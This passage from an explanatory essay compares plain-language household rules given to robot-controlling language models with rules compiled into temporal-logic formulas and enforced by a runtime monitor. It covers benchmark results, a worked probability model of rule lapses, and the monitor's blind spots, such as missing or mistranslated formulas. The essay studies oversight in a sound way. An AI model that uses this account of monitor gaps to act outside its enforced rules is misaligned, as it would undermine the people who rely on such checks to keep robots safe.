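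The comparison also put the version with rules in words at a disadvantage. To keep the tasks easy, every prompt included a worked example with the exact sequence of actions for the goal. In all three tasks that the appendix prints in full, copying that example breaks a rule. The plan for putting salmon in the fridge begins with a walk to the kitchen, but the first rule requires a visit to the bathroom before the kitchen. GPT-4 therefore had to depart from a plan that the prompt presented as correct. The version with the monitor received the same example, but the monitor stopped it when it copied the plan. Some of the 44% of runs with a breach may reflect the misleading example more than an inability to follow rules.

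GPT-4 followed the rules less reliably as more were added. On a real Spot robot, with two tasks and up to ten rules, GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt kept all of them in 75% of runs when there were fewer than five, and in none when there were more than five. The safety chip's rate stayed at 100%, again assuming that the formulas and the facts were correct. In three further tests, the rules made the task impossible. The safety chip detected this and stopped without breaking a rule, while GPT-4 with the rules in words tried to do the task anyway.

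### Rules in the prompt, three years later

Those figures come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4. *LUDIUS*, the benchmark that reversed the rule about serving elders first, tests much newer models. These models see panoramic pictures of the rooms and control a simulated household robot through commands such as moving, picking up, handing over and speaking. The household's rules stay in the prompt in plain English throughout a simulated week, and no formula or monitor enforces them.

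In one type of episode, which is close to the running example, a household rule requires the robot to knock and get permission before entering a closed private room. B is in such a room, and another resident tells the robot, "Go ask B about dinner." The robot should knock, ask to come in and, if B says no, ask about dinner from the doorway. It fails the episode if it enters without permission or refuses the errand. A monitor with the right formula would keep the robot out, but it wouldn't generate the alternative of asking from the doorway.

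A separate set of 100 episodes tests customs that a model can't assume by default. In these episodes, a family celebrates Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, with stated rules such as who receives food first and how to hand things to elders. For each model, the table shows the share of episodes passed, the share in which a judging model found that the robot had the right goal, and the share of commands the robot carried out.

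| Model | Passed | Right aim | Commands carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 56% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 82% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 82% | 91.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 85% | 90.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 88% | 93.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% | 92% | 86.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87% | 91% | 91.7% |

Open models, which a manufacturer could run inside the robot without an internet connection, ranged from 27% to 72%.

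The researchers reversed the rules in 11 of these episodes and looked at 57 combinations of model and episode in which the robot had passed under the original rule. The robot also passed under the reversed rule in 56 of them. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol used both hands to give an elder an object when the family's custom required it, and only one hand when the rule was reversed. The one failure occurred when Gemini 4 Argon used up its allowance of calls by repeatedly searching its memory.

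This is good evidence that the newer models do what the rule states, even when it goes against custom. It doesn't show that they follow rules 98% of the time, because the researchers selected the combinations that had already gone well. Only one of the 57 came from GPT-4o, so the result also provides almost no evidence about older models.

It is tempting to put 56% beside 87% and conclude that rules in words have nearly caught up with formulas. The two numbers measure different things:

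| | Yang and colleagues | *LUDIUS*, Seollal episodes |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as failure | breaking a rule at any moment | missing any requirement of the episode |
| The rules | one to five, often arbitrary, such as a limit on visits to the kitchen | one family's customs |
| Other people | none | simulated residents who talk and react |
| Who judges | an automaton | checks on objects and events, and a language model for speech |
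| Version with formulas | yes | no |

In *LUDIUS*, a robot fails if it doesn't deliver the soup, even if it keeps every rule. GPT-4o often wrote a reply without issuing the command to speak, so the residents heard nothing. Its 37% therefore understates how well it understood the rules, and the newer models' scores also include mistakes unrelated to norms. On the other hand, Yang and colleagues' rules were deliberately awkward, and a robot could break one by taking the natural route. Real families may also react differently from simulated ones, and the researchers caution that varying one family's customs doesn't show how models would cope with other households or cultures.

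### What formal storage adds

Even if every failure in *LUDIUS* came from dropped dishes, there would still be an argument for formulas, because a robot applies the same rule many times. A language model that works from the sentence interprets it again each time, whereas a translator interprets it once. If the resulting formula is right, the monitor applies it correctly whenever the sensors are right, but if it is wrong, the rule stays wrong until somebody notices.

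Suppose that a translator gets 5% of rules wrong, and that a language model with the rule in words breaks it on 1% of the occasions when that would be convenient. (Both numbers are invented.) The chance that the robot has never broken the rule is then:

| Occasions | Formula with a monitor | Rule in words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 95% | 82% |
| 100 | 95% | 37% |

Rules left in words do better at first, and formulas do better from the sixth occasion on. A successful check when the robot receives the rule would also raise every value in the middle column, but there is no single moment when anyone could check the right-hand column.

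The right-hand column assumes that the model's lapses are independent of each other, which may be wrong. If the model instead misreads the same 1% of rules every time and follows the rest perfectly, rules left in words stay at 99% however long the robot runs, and the formula never matches them. Finding out which is closer to the truth would take repeated runs of the same rule in slightly different situations, because a single score per episode can't distinguish the two.

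Formulas have a clearer advantage when a robot has to recall rules. The *LUDIUS* household rules are always in the prompt, but facts that residents mention in conversation go into a separate memory, which the robot has to search and which returns ten entries per search. A robot fetching a mop has no particular reason to search for "room 12" before taking a shortcut through it. A monitor doesn't depend on such a search, because it checks every action against every rule.

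Formulas also let software find contradictions before the robot runs into them. *LTLGuard* gives an example with three requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. No two of these contradict each other, since the first two are both true if nobody ever makes a request, but a solver finds that all three cannot be true together. In a household, these might be "Come into room 12 whenever I call", "Never enter room 12" and the fact that the speaker will call. The check depends on a correct translation, however. When the researchers reworded the second requirement as "requests are never granted", one version of their system translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", so the result no longer required all three to hold.

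The main argument against formulas is that they leave things out. Yang and colleagues' seven predicates could not express "Don't wake the baby", and a monitor can't prevent what its formulas can't express. A language model can at least try to apply that sentence. It can also treat a closed door with a voice behind it differently from an empty room. A monitor enforces its formulas whatever the consequences, so a missing exception can keep the robot out of a room where somebody needs help. In the more ordinary case, shown by the drop in success from 98% to 76%, a wrong formula stops the robot from completing its task but doesn't make it dangerous.

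Feng and colleagues' templates are a compromise. They are easier to read than LTL, and a motion filter can still enforce them, but they leave out anything that has no field, such as a time limit.

A robot can also keep both versions, with the sentence in the language model's prompt and the formula in a monitor. The model would then plan around the rule from the start, and the monitor would block any actions that broke it. If the model interpreted the sentence as allowing an action that the monitor blocked, the robot would have a specific reason to ask the speaker. Yang and colleagues didn't test this combination. Their model with the safety chip received no information about the rules until the monitor blocked an action, so their table compares words alone with formulas alone.

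A fair comparison would give one current model the same household rules in four ways: in words, as unchecked formulas, as formulas the speaker has checked by answering questions about cases, and in words and checked formulas together. The rules would have to come from people who don't know LTL. The comparison would count rule breaches separately from physical failures such as dropped dishes. A person who knows what the speaker wanted would have to judge the breaches, because an automaton built from the formulas would always agree with the monitor.
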